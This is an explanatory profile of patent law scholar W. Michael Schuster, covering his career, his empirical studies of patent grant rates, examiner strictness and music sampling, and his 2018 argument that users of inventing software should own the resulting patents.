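# W. Michael Schuster: career and research in patent law and artificial intelligence

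## Education, law practice and university posts

W. Michael (Mike) Schuster is an American legal scholar who studies intellectual property, the law covering inventions, creative works, brand names and business secrets. He is an associate professor of legal studies at the University of Georgia's Terry College of Business and a registered patent attorney. His first degree was in chemical engineering. Much of his research is empirical, based on data about subjects such as patent applications and not only on statutes and court opinions.

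Readers who know Schuster through artificial intelligence have probably encountered one of two bodies of work. In an early article, *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Ownership* (2018), Schuster asked who should hold the patent when software invents something. He and his co-authors later ran experiments on how people judge companies that use AI and are involved in intellectual property disputes.

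### From chemical engineering to law practice

According to his CV of August 2026, Schuster earned a bachelor of science in engineering from the University of Texas at Austin in June 2002. He earned a JD, the graduate degree that most American lawyers take, from South Texas College of Law in Houston in December 2007, finishing third in his class. In May 2009 he received an LLM, a shorter master's degree for people who already have a law degree, from New York University. He studied trade regulation, a field that centers on competition law, and his thesis became a law review article on how a court decision about process patents affects the incentive to invent.

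From June 2006 to May 2007, while still a law student, Schuster was a patent agent and law clerk at the Houston firm Crain, Caton & James. A patent agent is registered with the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) to represent inventors before it, writing their applications and arguing for them with examiners. A patent attorney does the same work but is also a licensed lawyer, who can advise on contracts and take a dispute to court.

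Patent attorneys and patent agents take the same exam. According to the USPTO's *Becoming a patent practitioner*, it has 100 multiple-choice questions, split over two three-hour sessions. Ten questions are unscored, and candidates must answer 63 of the other 90 correctly to pass. The office then looks into each candidate's character, in part by publishing the names of those who passed and inviting comments for 45 days. A candidate who files a certificate of good standing from a state's highest court becomes a patent attorney, and one without a law license becomes an agent. A law student with an engineering degree can therefore represent inventors as an agent before being licensed to practice law.

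A law degree is neither necessary nor sufficient for this legal qualification. Candidates need scientific or technical training before they can sit the exam. The legal basis for this requirement is a statute that lets the USPTO's director require practitioners to show that they can give applicants "valuable service". The practical reason is that an application has to describe an invention fully enough for a skilled person to make it, and someone who doesn't understand the technology is unlikely to manage that. The USPTO's *General Requirements Bulletin* (2025) lists degrees that qualify a candidate automatically, including chemical engineering. People with other degrees can qualify through coursework, such as 24 semester hours of physics at the level that physics majors take. Courses in mathematics and patent law don't count.

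People with practical experience can also qualify, but they generally have to pass a standard engineering test. The list of degrees that qualify automatically changes slowly. In August 2026 the patent office added biomedical science but left out degrees in AI, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Expands Category A Patent Bar Admission Criteria to Include Biomedical Science* (2026). Only one applicant in the previous three years had held a degree in applied AI, and the office found that AI programs differ a good deal in how technical they are. Schuster and three co-authors are analyzing data on whether technical credentials lead to better patent work.

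Schuster worked as a law clerk at Crain, Caton & James and then, in the summer of 2007, at the law firm Patterson & Sheridan and at Shell Oil. In US firms and companies, law clerks are usually students who do research and drafting under a lawyer's supervision. He later clerked for two federal judges in Houston, a job typically held by a recent graduate who researches the judge's cases and helps draft the rulings. He worked for Jeff Bohm, a bankruptcy judge, from March to August 2008, and for Kenneth Hoyt, a judge on the district court, which tries patent infringement suits, from September 2009 to September 2010.

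Schuster practiced longest at Vinson & Elkins, a Houston law firm, where he was an associate, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner. He spent the summer of 2009 there, between his LLM and his second clerkship, and returned from September 2010 to February 2015. He specialized in intellectual property, according to *Mike Schuster*, his faculty profile at the University of Georgia's Terry College. During these years he also wrote for academic journals, including a 2011 article on how often higher courts reverse technically trained judges in patent cases. In the fall of 2014 he taught business law part-time at the University of Houston–Downtown. His August 2026 CV still lists his registration as a patent attorney but marks his Texas law license as inactive.

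### Legal studies in a business school

Schuster moved into full-time academic work in August 2015 as an assistant professor at Oklahoma State University's Spears School of Business. He spent part of 2018 as a visiting assistant professor at the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business. In 2019 he moved to the Terry College, again as an assistant professor, and he became an associate professor in 2023. During 2024–25 he was also a visiting lecturer at Georgia Tech's Scheller College of Business.

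All of these are business schools, so a reader who knows only law schools may misread the titles. Law school professors mainly teach future lawyers, while a professor of legal studies in a business school teaches future managers, accountants and founders, who need to know enough law to run a company and to tell when to call a lawyer. The standard course has a name like "Legal Environment of Business", and Schuster has taught it in both Oklahoma and Georgia. The departments also combine law with other subjects. Oklahoma State University's *Schuster, Michael*, a profile from his years there, lists him in a Department of Economics and Legal Studies in Business. Orozco, a law-trained professor at Florida State University's business school, is in a department that also covers insurance and real estate (Orozco, 2025).

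Publishing also differs between law and business schools, though not sharply. At most American law reviews, law students choose and edit the articles. Legal scholars at business schools publish in those reviews, but they also have their own professional association, the Academy of Legal Studies in Business, and journals such as the peer-reviewed *American Business Law Journal*. Schuster's 2018 article on AI appeared in a law review, while six of his papers have appeared in the *American Business Law Journal*, where he was a staff editor from 2024 to 2026. The Academy gave him its early career award in 2023. His interest in data probably did not come from economist colleagues at business schools, since his 2011 article on judges appeared four years before his first post at one.

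Since 2020, Schuster has held a courtesy appointment at the University of Georgia School of Law, a secondary title for a professor whose main post is in another department. He is also working toward a master's degree in linguistics at Georgia and expects to finish in the fall of 2027. The linguistics department's page on him, the University of Georgia's *Mike Schuster*, mentions research involving both linguistics and intellectual property, and some of his studies treat the wording of patent applications as data.

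### Patents, inventors and owners

At Oklahoma State, Schuster taught patent law to undergraduates and edited a free textbook for the course, *Patent Law and Managing Investments in Technology* (2017). The book is a good introduction because it assumes no knowledge of law.

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention in the United States, generally for 20 years from the application date. It doesn't give the owner permission to make the invention, though newcomers often assume it does. Suppose one firm has a patent on a pump and a second firm patents a better valve for it. The second firm can stop everyone else, including the first firm, from using the valve, but it can't sell the improved pump without the first firm's consent. In return for a patent, the inventor has to explain the invention to the public, and the USPTO publishes most applications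 18 months after filing. Owners must also pay fees three times over the life of the patent to keep it in force.

Patent owners have to enforce their patents themselves by suing in federal court. According to Schuster's textbook, the defendant will almost always argue that the patent is invalid, for example because the invention wasn't new. If the court agrees, the owner loses both the case and the patent.

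An examiner must first approve the application. Lawyers call the exchange between applicant and examiner patent prosecution, though it has nothing to do with criminal charges. The most important part of the application is its claims, each a single sentence that defines exactly what the applicant wants to own. The examiner reads the claims broadly, searches for earlier technology (the "prior art") and sends the applicant a written opinion called an office action. Above all, the invention must be new and must not have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field.

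Smith (2024), in *The patent examination process*, a set of USPTO training slides, applies the novelty and obviousness tests to a made-up application. Claim 1 covers a vehicle with four wheels, a fabric top and a seat. The drawing shows a car, but the examiner finds a Conestoga wagon, a covered wagon of the American frontier. Claim 1 fails for lack of novelty because the wagon has every element of it. Claim 2 adds a heated steering wheel. The wagon does not rule out claim 2, because no wagon has a heated steering wheel and nobody would think of fitting one to a vehicle with neither a steering wheel nor electricity. The examiner then finds a 1957 convertible and a publication about an SUV whose heated steering wheel keeps the driver's hands warm. A vehicle technician would see a reason to put the SUV's heated wheel in the convertible, so claim 2 is obvious, even though no earlier vehicle had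 all of its features.

A rejection like this usually starts a negotiation. The applicant replies, generally by narrowing the claims and arguing for what is left, and the examiner looks again. The second office action may be labelled "final", but the applicant can still appeal to a panel of three administrative judges or pay a fee to continue the examination. When an application doesn't become a patent, it is often because the applicant gave up. The share of applications in a group that become patents is the group's grant rate, which Schuster's data studies use a great deal. It reflects the applicants' persistence and money as well as the quality of their inventions, so differences between groups are hard to interpret.

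The application must also name the right inventor, which the law defines as a person who conceived the invention. Conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention, clear enough that a skilled person could build it without undue experimentation. Schuster's 2018 article discusses court cases in which people's contributions fell short of this test. In one, Joseph Benson had suggested a part for a massaging car seat, but he was not an inventor because the part was already common in earlier seats. In another, Jack Byrd had the idea of a remote online backup service in the early 1990s, but he lacked the skills to build it and handed the project to other employees. The court held that naming a goal is different from working out how to reach it.

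In November 2025 the USPTO replaced its guidance on inventions that people make with the help of AI. The law firm Knobbe Martens reads the new version as keeping conception as the central test.

However, the inventor very often doesn't own the patent. A patent is property, and the inventor can transfer it in writing, which lawyers call an assignment. For example, an engineer's employment contract may require her to assign her inventions to the company. If she invents a quieter pump and signs the assignment, and the company applies for the patent, the patent names her as the inventor but the company owns it. The company decides whether to license it or sue over it, and she would need the company's permission to make the pump herself. If the company doesn't record the assignment with the USPTO within three months, a later buyer who paid for the patent without knowing about the first transfer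 may have a better claim to it.

A company once hired Barry Schwab to create a video product for car marketing. Schwab patented the result, and the company went to court, arguing that it should count as a co-inventor because it had assigned him the work and financed it. The court rejected this argument because paying for an invention is not the same as conceiving it. If a patent leaves out a true inventor, the owner can lose the whole patent.

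A company's title to a patent therefore traces back to at least one person who had the idea. Schuster's 2018 article is about what should happen when no person had the idea.

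## Empirical research on patents and other intellectual property

Most legal scholars study what the law means or should be, but empirical researchers study what happens under it. They collect many decisions by judges, officials or companies and look for patterns that can't be seen in a single case. This approach has more in common with medical research than with legal argument, and it can go wrong in the same ways. Schuster has had to deal with two of these problems: a sample may be too small to show anything, and two groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

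### Technically trained judges

Schuster published *Claim Construction and Technical Training* in 2011, while practicing law at Vinson & Elkins. Claim construction is the part of a patent suit in which the judge decides what the words of the claims mean, and it often settles the dispute. If "fastener" in a claim covers only screws and bolts, for example, a competitor who uses glue probably doesn't infringe. The Federal Circuit, which hears all appeals in patent cases, has reversed a large percentage of trial judges' claim constructions. Schuster asked whether judges with technical training were reversed less often.

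Written Description (2011), a patent law blog, described the method when the article was still a working paper. Schuster counted judges as technically trained if they had an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and found 28 among 617. Eight of the 28 had made 19 claim construction decisions that he could use. He compared their reversal rate with the overall rate in David Schwartz's *Practice Makes Perfect*, which had found that experience with claim construction didn't make judges less likely to be reversed. Schuster found that technical training didn't either.

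With only nineteen decisions, the study could have missed a large benefit. If the true reversal rate were one in three, chance alone could easily move the rate in a sample of this size by 20 percentage points in either direction. Schuster also pointed out that training might help only with patents in the judge's own field, or that claim construction might be "inherently indeterminate", in which case no degree would help much. And a reversal shows only that the Federal Circuit disagreed with the judge, not necessarily that the judge was wrong.

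Kumar views expertise more favorably, arguing that it probably makes claim construction more accurate. In several European patent courts, technically qualified judges decide cases alongside legally trained ones, while American judges mostly learn the technology from experts the parties hire. Both authors could be right, because a judge who studied chemistry decades ago offers much less expertise than a colleague whose job is to understand the technology.

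### Race, gender and grant rates

Schuster, Davis and colleagues (2020) studied more than 3.9 million US applications from 2000 to 2015 in *An Empirical Study of Patent Grant Rates*. Earlier researchers had mostly counted the patents that women and minorities receive. A low count may only mean that few of them apply, so the team measured how often applicants succeeded. After controlling for other variables, they found that women and nonwhite inventors were significantly less likely to get a patent. The result for women confirmed earlier work, but nobody had studied grant rates by race before. The team expected an additional disadvantage for inventors who were both female and nonwhite, but did not find one.

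"Significantly" is a statistical term here. With millions of applications, even a tiny gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so the size of the gap matters more. In *Race and Gender in the USPTO*, a law student's summary of the study, Black (2020) reports that women were 62% as likely as men to get a patent. That may be a misreading of an odds ratio, which such analyses often produce. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If men's grant rate were 70%, an odds ratio of 0.62 would put women's at about 59%, whereas "62% as likely" would put it at 43%.

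The USPTO doesn't ask inventors for their race or gender, so Schuster's team inferred both by comparing names with databases that link them to race and gender. This method is common. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Female participation in inventorship* (2026) also infers inventors' sex from their given names. For the analysis of race, the team included only people whose names indicated a racial group with at least 90% likelihood, according to *Study Led by Scholar at the University of Georgia Finds Racial Gap*, a news item in the *Journal of Blacks in Higher Education*.

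Names sometimes suggest the wrong gender, and random errors of this kind make the measured gap between men and women smaller than the true one. Suppose the true grant rates are 70% for men and 60% for women. If 10% of the people labelled as women are men, and 2% of those labelled as men are women, the measured rates will be 69.8% for men and 61% for women, a gap of 8.8 points instead of 10. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error shares.

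Mistakes in inferring race are probably not random. Many Black Americans have surnames that are also common among white Americans, while many Asian and Hispanic surnames are more distinctive. A 90% threshold therefore tends to leave out Black inventors, and those who remain may not be typical. A single figure for all nonwhite inventors can also hide differences between groups. According to Black, the study had some indications that Asian applicants did better than Black and Hispanic ones.

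### Why a gap doesn't prove bias

Examiners could cause a gap in grant rates between women and men by treating equally good applications differently. The gap would also appear if women worked more often in fields where patents are hard to get, had less experienced attorneys, or had less money to continue after a rejection. Researchers can control for the field, but not for every difference between applications.

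Schuster and his co-authors therefore ran a second test, comparing women with clearly feminine names to women with androgynous names. An examiner can identify the first group as women from the file but not the second, and there is no obvious reason for the second group to have better inventions. The women with feminine names were less likely to get patents. In the equivalent test for race, nonwhite inventors with race-neutral or white-sounding names did no better than those with distinctive names. The authors concluded that some of the bias against women arises at the USPTO, but that their evidence does not support the same conclusion about minorities.

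In Women In Academia Report's *Study Led by Scholar at the University of Georgia Finds Gender Gap* (2020), Schuster summed up the first result as "Jessica is less likely to get a patent than Jake." He added that there was no "definite evidence" that implicit (unconscious) bias was the cause.

The name test is clever, but it depends on finding women whose names don't reveal their gender. If some men are mistakenly included in that group, they will raise its grant rate, and the result will look like bias against women with recognizably female names. Other evidence is mixed. In *To Grant or Not to Grant*, Gu, Mao and Qin also found that women's disadvantage shrinks when examiners are less likely to know an inventor's gender. But a Stanford Law School post discusses an earlier study of grant rates in which the first inventor's gender had little effect beyond that person's share of the team. The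 first inventor's name commonly identifies an application during prosecution, so if examiners were reacting to names, it should have mattered more than the others.

The best-documented alternative explanation is that women give up sooner. Aneja, Reshef and Subramani, in *Attrition and the Gender Innovation Gap*, studied almost one million applications. After an early rejection, women were 3.3 to 7.3 percentage points less likely than men to continue, and this accounted for more than half of the overall gap. Applicants who give up after a first rejection may lose a patent they could have won. This explanation doesn't entirely rule out examiner bias. Gu and colleagues found that women are also less likely to win approval in the first office action, so more of them have to decide whether to continue.

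Another possibility is that the applications differ in value or quality. Schuster examines this in *Do Variations in Value Explain Gendered Outcomes in Patent Law?*, forthcoming in the *Ohio State Technology Law Journal*. A shorter version, for a volume from the World Intellectual Property Organization, uses owners' decisions about whether to pay maintenance fees as evidence. An owner who pays to keep a patent in force presumably thinks it is worth more than the fee. If women's inventions were generally less valuable, the patents on them should lapse more often.

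Renewal rates are hard to interpret because only granted patents have maintenance fees. If men and women submit equally good applications but examiners hold women to a higher standard, the patents granted to women will be better on average, and owners will renew them more often. Gu and colleagues found that patents granted to women had significantly higher economic value, which they interpreted as a sign of a higher standard. If women's applications were weaker and the standard was also higher, the two effects could cancel out and renewal rates would look equal.

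Renewal also depends on the employer. In *Patent Outcomes and the Gender Composition of Teams*, Bar and Zhang (2024) found that workplace differences explain a significant part of the gender gap in several patent outcomes, including renewals. A company with a large legal budget may renew patents that a university would drop. Fee data can therefore be evidence against the value explanation, but they probably aren't conclusive on their own.

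Schuster's study with Goodman, *Gender Inventorship Equity in Patent Prosecution*, appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 and concerns the exchange with the patent examiner. *Closing the Gender Patenting Gap*, an article from the engineering society ASME that refers to the study, summarizes research finding that women's US patent applications are rejected more often, succeed less often on appeal and are more often abandoned after early pushback. Studying the stages of prosecution separately helps to show where women are at a disadvantage, which matters because a delay in answering a rejection calls for a different remedy from an unfair rejection. But each stage affects which applications reach the next. Applicants decide whether to appeal, for example, so appealed cases are not a representative sample of all rejections. Schuster and Goodman have since submitted a paper on whether the genders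 of the inventor, the attorney and the examiner interact.

The right remedy for the gap depends on its cause. In 2020, Schuster and his co-authors suggested anonymous examination and training for examiners. Black objected that anonymity would do little for inventors who file without an attorney or who meet the examiner in an interview. In *Gendered Words and Patent Grant Rates* (2026), Gerhardt, Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues, including Schuster, applied machine learning to the text of applications and found that the wording often reveals the inventor's gender. They therefore question whether hiding names would be enough.

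### The luck of the examiner draw

Men and women differ in many ways that researchers can't observe, but random assignment can create similar groups. The USPTO sends each application to a unit that specializes in its technology, and the unit assigns it at random to an examiner. Some examiners grant far more patents than others. Because this assignment doesn't depend on the invention, researchers can attribute later differences to the examiner with more confidence. In *What Is a Patent Worth*, Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist (2020) used this method to study startups and found that those with lenient examiners had 55% higher employment growth on average.

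Schuster (2023), in *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes*, studied how the examiner affects the patents that survive. He measured strictness by how readily examiners reject applications as obvious or not novel. Patents from lenient examiners tended to be broader. Their owners were more willing to pay maintenance fees, and the stock market responded more strongly when the USPTO granted them.

This is surprising because lenient examiners also approve weak applications that stricter colleagues would refuse, which should lower the average value of their patents. A likely explanation is that strict examiners make applicants narrow their claims, and a narrow patent blocks fewer competitors. Value here means value to the owner. A patent that is broader than the invention justifies can be worth a great deal to its owner and still be bad for everyone else.

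Schuster also measured noise, the term psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors use for random variation between people who ought to reach the same decision. Experienced examiners varied less in how they handled novelty, with some evidence that they varied more on obviousness. This is plausible because obviousness leaves more room for judgment than novelty does, and examiners may develop their own habits over time.

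He then tested which examiners decide correctly, using "twin" applications, which seek protection for related inventions in both the United States and Europe, and treating the European Patent Office's decision as correct. Strict American examiners agreed with the European office more often, both in granting patents and in rejecting applications. Other researchers use the same standard, but it is the weakest part of the study. European law differs from American law, for instance on software, so two careful examiners can properly reach different results. Companies also tend to file abroad only when an invention seems worth the cost, so twin applications aren't typical.

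An examiner's strictness may matter less once a patent reaches court. Metro, Moshiri and Avery found that it had no significant effect on overall infringement outcomes, although patents that went through more office actions did worse in infringement cases. Schuster's proposed remedies include "noise audits" to find the parts of examination where decisions vary most, and possibly AI tools to make those decisions more consistent.

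### Firms that challenge patents for profit

Schuster was interested in doubtful patents well before the examiner study. His 2016 and 2017 articles discuss what he calls invalidity assertion entities, firms that make money by attacking other people's patents. They use inter partes review, a procedure in which the USPTO reconsiders a patent it has already granted. Almost anyone other than the owner can request a review, so a firm with no product at stake can threaten to do so and offer to drop the matter for a payment. Economists call this rent seeking because the firm captures existing wealth without producing anything.

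The business mirrors that of patent assertion entities, which buy patents and sue on them. According to *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (2026), companies that make no products now file roughly half of all US patent suits, and most of these companies are patent assertion entities. The subtitle of Schuster's 2017 paper, *Rent Seeking as a Tool to Discourage Patent Trolls*, presents the business as a possible check on these entities. But a firm that wants payment can just as easily threaten an inventor who has a good patent and little money for lawyers. Schuster's CV shows that he presented the paper's idea in July 2015, the month before he started at Oklahoma State.

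### Music sampling, copyright and trademarks

Copyright law raises a similar question about harm, because American courts deciding whether to excuse copying as fair use consider, among other things, whether it hurts the market for the original. Lawyers usually argue about this in the abstract, but sales figures can provide evidence. Schuster has studied sampling, in which a musician uses part of someone else's recording in a new one. His 2015 article examined songs sampled by Girl Talk, whose album *All Day* consists largely of samples, and according to press coverage, sales of the sampled songs had risen. The title of a 2019 article with Mitchell and Brown, *Sampling Increases Music Sales*, is also its conclusion. The main difficulty with this research is that musicians choose what to sample. If they prefer songs that are already coming back into fashion, sales would have risen anyway. Even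 if sampling does increase sales, the original artist may lose the license fee.

Schuster has also applied the methods of the grant-rate study to trademarks. *An Empirical Study of Gender and Race in Trademark Prosecution* (Schuster, Marcowitz-Bitton and Gerhardt, 2021) was the first study to analyze how race and gender correlate with success in trademark applications. He and Bedi proposed an objective measure of a trademark's fame, which matters because famous marks get stronger protection. He has also written about trademarks for cannabis products, and his CV lists citations of that work by a federal court in New York, the Georgia Court of Appeals and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

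### Citations by officials

The 2020 grant-rate study has received the most official attention. In February 2023, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Sheila Jackson Lee wrote to Kathi Vidal, then director of the USPTO (Office of Senator Warren, 2023). They cited the study and an article by Colleen Chien for the statement that minority inventors are less likely than white inventors to receive patents, and a different study for the gap between men and women. They asked what causes these gaps and what the USPTO was doing to collect demographic data, and suggested that the office might be making the gaps worse. They cited the 2020 study accurately, but it supports the suggestion about the USPTO's role only for women, not for minorities.

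According to his CV, the Patent Public Advisory Committee, which advises the USPTO, cited the same study in its November 2023 annual report. The CV also lists a citation in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 2021 and a presentation to the USPTO's director and staff in June 2020.

According to Schuster's CV, the 2015 article on sampling is cited in Advocate General Emiliou's opinion of June 17, 2025, in a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. An advocate general gives the court a nonbinding opinion before the judges rule. The case concerns a track the German company Pelham released in 1997, which used a two-second sample of a recording by the electronic group Kraftwerk. The issue was whether sampling can count as pastiche, which EU law allows without permission.

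The court ruled on April 14, 2026 and substantially agreed with the advocate general, according to IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026). To qualify, a pastiche must be in recognizable dialogue with the earlier work, and concealed imitation doesn't count. Evidence about sales has little bearing on that test. It would matter more under the "three-step test", a general limit on copyright exceptions under which courts consider whether a use interferes with the normal exploitation of the work, but IPKat notes that the court did not explicitly consider the three-step test.

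## The 2018 article on who should own AI-made inventions

On February 13, 2017, Schuster sent the USPTO a Freedom of Information Act request for any instructions, formal or informal, on how examiners should handle an application that names a non-human inventor. On March 9 the office answered that it had none. *Crediting Artificial Intelligence*, Tush's profile for Oklahoma State's business school, describes this request as the start of Schuster's research on the subject.

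Schuster's CV lists three talks on who should own AI-made inventions: at Texas A&M in October 2017, the University of Florida in February 2018 and the University of Surrey in England in March 2018. *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Ownership* then appeared in volume 75 of the *Washington and Lee Law Review*, at page 1945. A 2020 report to the European Commission on developments in AI cited it.

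By then the USPTO had unknowingly granted patents on inventions made by software. Tush reports, for example, that a program named the Invention Machine created a system controller, and the patent went to the people who had given the program its background information. Applicants didn't disclose the software's role because they weren't sure how the office would react.

### Inventions without an inventor

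Schuster uses genetic algorithms to show how software can invent. An engineer describes a design as a list of numbers, such as the lengths and angles of an engine part, and the program fills in many such lists at random. It scores each design, throws out the worst and makes new ones by swapping numbers between the rest. It also changes a few numbers at random to try a wider variety of designs. It then scores the designs again and repeats the process until one is good enough or a set number of rounds has passed. General Electric used genetic algorithms to design jet engines, and Hitachi used them to design a quieter nose for a bullet train.

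The person running such a program may give it known information, set its goal and pay for it. Courts had already held that none of this makes someone an inventor, in cases involving Joseph Benson's car seat, Jack Byrd's backup service and Barry Schwab's employer. Schuster gave Tush the example of a microwave oven that cooks a chicken in two minutes. If someone asks a program for such an oven and the program designs one, no human has conceived it.

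Schuster concludes that people who use inventing software aren't inventors. These cases don't support so broad a conclusion, because users often do more than set a goal. Ryan Abbott (2019), a law professor at Surrey, agrees that software can invent on its own. But in comments to the USPTO, he pointed out that a user may make an inventive contribution by how they instruct the software or by picking the right solution from many. Schuster's ownership question arises only for inventions where no user made such a contribution, and nobody knows how many there are.

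### Why the first owner matters

A patent normally belongs first to the inventor, so an invention with no human inventor needs a different rule. Schuster looked for one in the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase. Under the theorem, if rights are clearly defined and bargaining costs nothing, the rights end up with whoever values them most, regardless of who held them first.

Schuster explains this with a railroad whose sparks set fire to a farmer's wheat, doing $200 of damage for every train it runs per day. With seven trains a day, the railroad earns $1,350 and the farmer $100, or $1,450 together. With four trains, they earn $900 and $700, for the highest possible total of $1,600. If the law lets the railroad burn the wheat for free, it will start with seven trains, but the farmer can offer it $500 to run only four. The railroad then has $1,400 and the farmer $200, so both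 are better off. If the law makes the railroad pay for the damage, it earns the most, $100, by running four trains. The railroad runs four trains in either case, and the law affects only how the money is divided.

In reality, bargaining costs money. The parties have to find each other, agree on a price and pay their lawyers. If this costs more than they would gain from the deal, the right stays where the law first put it. Schuster therefore argues that the law should give the right to the party that would have bought it if bargaining were free.

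In his main example, a company sells software that produces inventions. Customers pay $50 for a copy, and each copy also produces a patent worth $10. The 100th copy costs $30.01 to make, and every further copy costs one cent more than the last. (Schuster notes that costs usually fall as output rises, but this doesn't affect the point.) If someone else gets the patents and the company receives nothing for them, it will stop at the 2,099th copy, which costs $50 to make. But each copy is worth $60 in total, so it would be efficient to continue to the 3,099th. The first missing copy would have cost $50.01 and added $9.99 of net value, and all 1,000 missing copies would have added $4,995.

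If bargaining were free, the maker would get the full $60 whoever received the patent. Schuster imagines the law giving the patent to a person who merely notices the invention in the software's output. The AI user would buy the patent from that person for up to $10. Knowing this, the maker would demand up to $10 from the same person before producing the copy. Schuster admits this is "a bit unrealistic". Giving the patent to the AI user replaces these three payments with one. A customer who will own the patent is willing to pay up to $60 for the software, so the maker receives the patent's value through the software's price.

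The maker would also benefit from owning the patent itself, but it would usually have to sell it to a company that can use it. Elsewhere in the article, Schuster supposes that such a sale costs the seller $1 in legal fees. Adding this cost to the software example gives the following results:

| Who gets the patent first | What the maker earns per copy | Copies made |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else, and the maker gets nothing for it | $50 | 2,099 |
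| The maker, which spends $1 to sell it to the AI user | $59 | 2,999 |
| The AI user, who pays for it in the price of the software | $60 | 3,099 |

The last two rows differ only because selling the patent costs $1. If a sale cost only a few cents, it would hardly matter whether the maker or the user got the patent first, but if it cost more than $10, a maker that got the patent first would keep it, even if it had no use for it.

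The example also assumes that everyone knows what each patent will be worth. In practice, a few customers might get very valuable patents and most might get none. Customers who doubt they will invent anything won't pay for patents in advance, so the maker will receive less than the patents' full value.

### Who values a patent most

A patent has several uses besides keeping competitors out and charging higher prices. Schuster adds that a startup can show it to investors as a sign of good research. A company can also use patents to block a rival's plans or to keep rivals from blocking its own. If a competitor sues, a company with patents can sue back, and the two often settle by licensing their patents to each other. All of this is worth more to a company that sells products in the relevant market, because a company with no products there has no competitors to exclude and no sales to protect.

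The exception is income from licensing and lawsuits, which any owner can pursue. Schuster treats this income as about equal for everyone, although a company that knows the technology may be better at licensing it.

He then considers who is likely to be in the market. Programmers and software companies mostly sell software. IBM's customers used its Watson system in finance, law and medicine, but IBM didn't run law offices or hospitals. The engineers who review the software's output know the field, but they usually work for a manufacturer and don't sell anything themselves. AI users, such as General Electric with its engines, typically buy the software to improve products they already sell. Schuster therefore concludes that AI users should get the patents.

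### The case for the software's owner

Abbott proposes a different rule, under which the patent would name the AI as the inventor and belong to the AI's owner. Abbott argues that this fits the way the law treats other property and gives people the strongest reason to build inventing machines. A 2016 article by Abbott also uses Watson as an example. IBM lets outside developers use Watson without selling it to them. If these developers owned whatever Watson invented, IBM might restrict access, but if IBM owned the inventions, it would want as many users as possible. Companies that preferred another arrangement could write it into their contracts.

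The two proposals often give the patent to the same party. A manufacturer that buys inventing software outright both owns and uses it, so it gets the patent under either rule. The proposals differ when a developer licenses the software or rents out access, because the developer still owns the software and the customer only uses it.

In that situation, Schuster's pricing argument is a fairly good answer to the Watson example. IBM has no reason to turn customers away if it can charge more for access with patent rights, and Abbott mentions that users might pay such a fee. The remaining disagreement is about which rule costs less to operate.

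Schuster argues that giving patents to software companies would help patent assertion entities, which he had already examined in his work on patent challenges. Once a software company had sold licenses to everyone who wanted one, it couldn't use the patent and would rationally sell it for any price above zero, and patent assertion entities look for cheap patents. The problem is real, but Schuster's rule wouldn't eliminate it, because manufacturers also sell patents they no longer need, and patent assertion entities buy from bankrupt companies.

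His argument about policing is stronger. If the software company owned every invention, a customer with a valuable one would be tempted to name an employee as the inventor and apply for the patent itself. To catch this, the software company would have to compare its customers' patent applications with its software's output, which would require patent lawyers and experts in every field where customers use the software. It might then have to sue its customers. Abbott similarly argues that developers that sell their software outright would struggle to monitor machines they no longer own.

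### Would software companies do the inventing themselves?

A software company could get around Schuster's rule by running the software itself and becoming an AI user. Schuster predicted this would be rare, based on Coase's earlier work on why companies do some tasks themselves and pay other companies to do the rest. Suppose a task costs a company $50 to do itself, and another company offers to do it for $45. If arranging the contract costs $5.01, the first company saves a cent by doing the work itself.

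Schuster expected the comparison to favor outside companies when the task is inventing. A software company doesn't know which inventions an industry will need, can't easily tell good ones from bad, and can't see other companies' private plans. It would have to pay for this knowledge or end up with patents of little value.

Some AI developers now invent in other fields anyway. Insilico Medicine, which develops AI for drug discovery, used its AI to find a new target for treating a lung disease and a drug that acts on that target. The drug, rentosertib, has entered Phase II clinical trials. The Chinese internet company Tencent used a system it built to design an enzyme that still works at about 85°C. These cases reveal a weakness in Schuster's prediction, though two aren't enough to show that such inventions are common. He assumed that software companies would have to get their knowledge of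 an industry from people. Insilico's AI supplied part of that knowledge by choosing the target, although the company still needed scientists to make and test the drug.

The Insilico case is consistent with Schuster's choice of owner, because a company that takes its own drug through trials is both an AI user and a participant in the drug market. But Tencent mainly sells games and online services, so if it patented the enzyme, the AI user would own a patent in a market where it doesn't compete, and Schuster's reason for preferring AI users would no longer apply.

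Contracts fit his choice better. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, for example, assigned to the customer any rights OpenAI had in the software's output. The Coase theorem predicts this if customers value those rights more than the developer does. The terms are only weak evidence about patents, because they cover all output, most of which is not an invention. The contracts also suggest that the first owner matters less than Schuster thought, because one sentence in a standard contract can transfer the rights of millions of customers at almost no cost.

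### Should anyone own them?

Schuster told Tush that he "assumed the Patent Office was going to grant" patents on AI inventions. The article leaves the question of whether it should to future research, but outlines some of the arguments. Without patents, companies would have a reason to keep AI inventions secret or to falsely name a human inventor, which the USPTO rarely checks for. But if AI makes inventing cheap, companies may invent without the reward of a patent. Large numbers of cheap patents could also make it hard for other companies to sell anything without infringing one.

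This assumption affects the software example too. Schuster counts the $10 patent as a gain to society, but a patent is often valuable because it lets its owner charge customers higher prices. If the invention would have existed without the patent, the $10 may simply move from customers to the owner, with no gain to society. The maker should then stop when a copy costs $50, and a rule that encourages it to continue to $60 is wasteful. The company that values a patent most may also be the one that can raise its prices most.

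### The law since 2018

American courts have since rejected the assumption. Stephen Thaler applied for patents on two inventions and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. Abbott, who was part of the group behind these applications, had argued that the law could allow an AI inventor. The patent statute defines an inventor as an "individual", but Congress wasn't thinking about machines when it chose that word, and Abbott urged the USPTO not to read it literally. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that "individual" means a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

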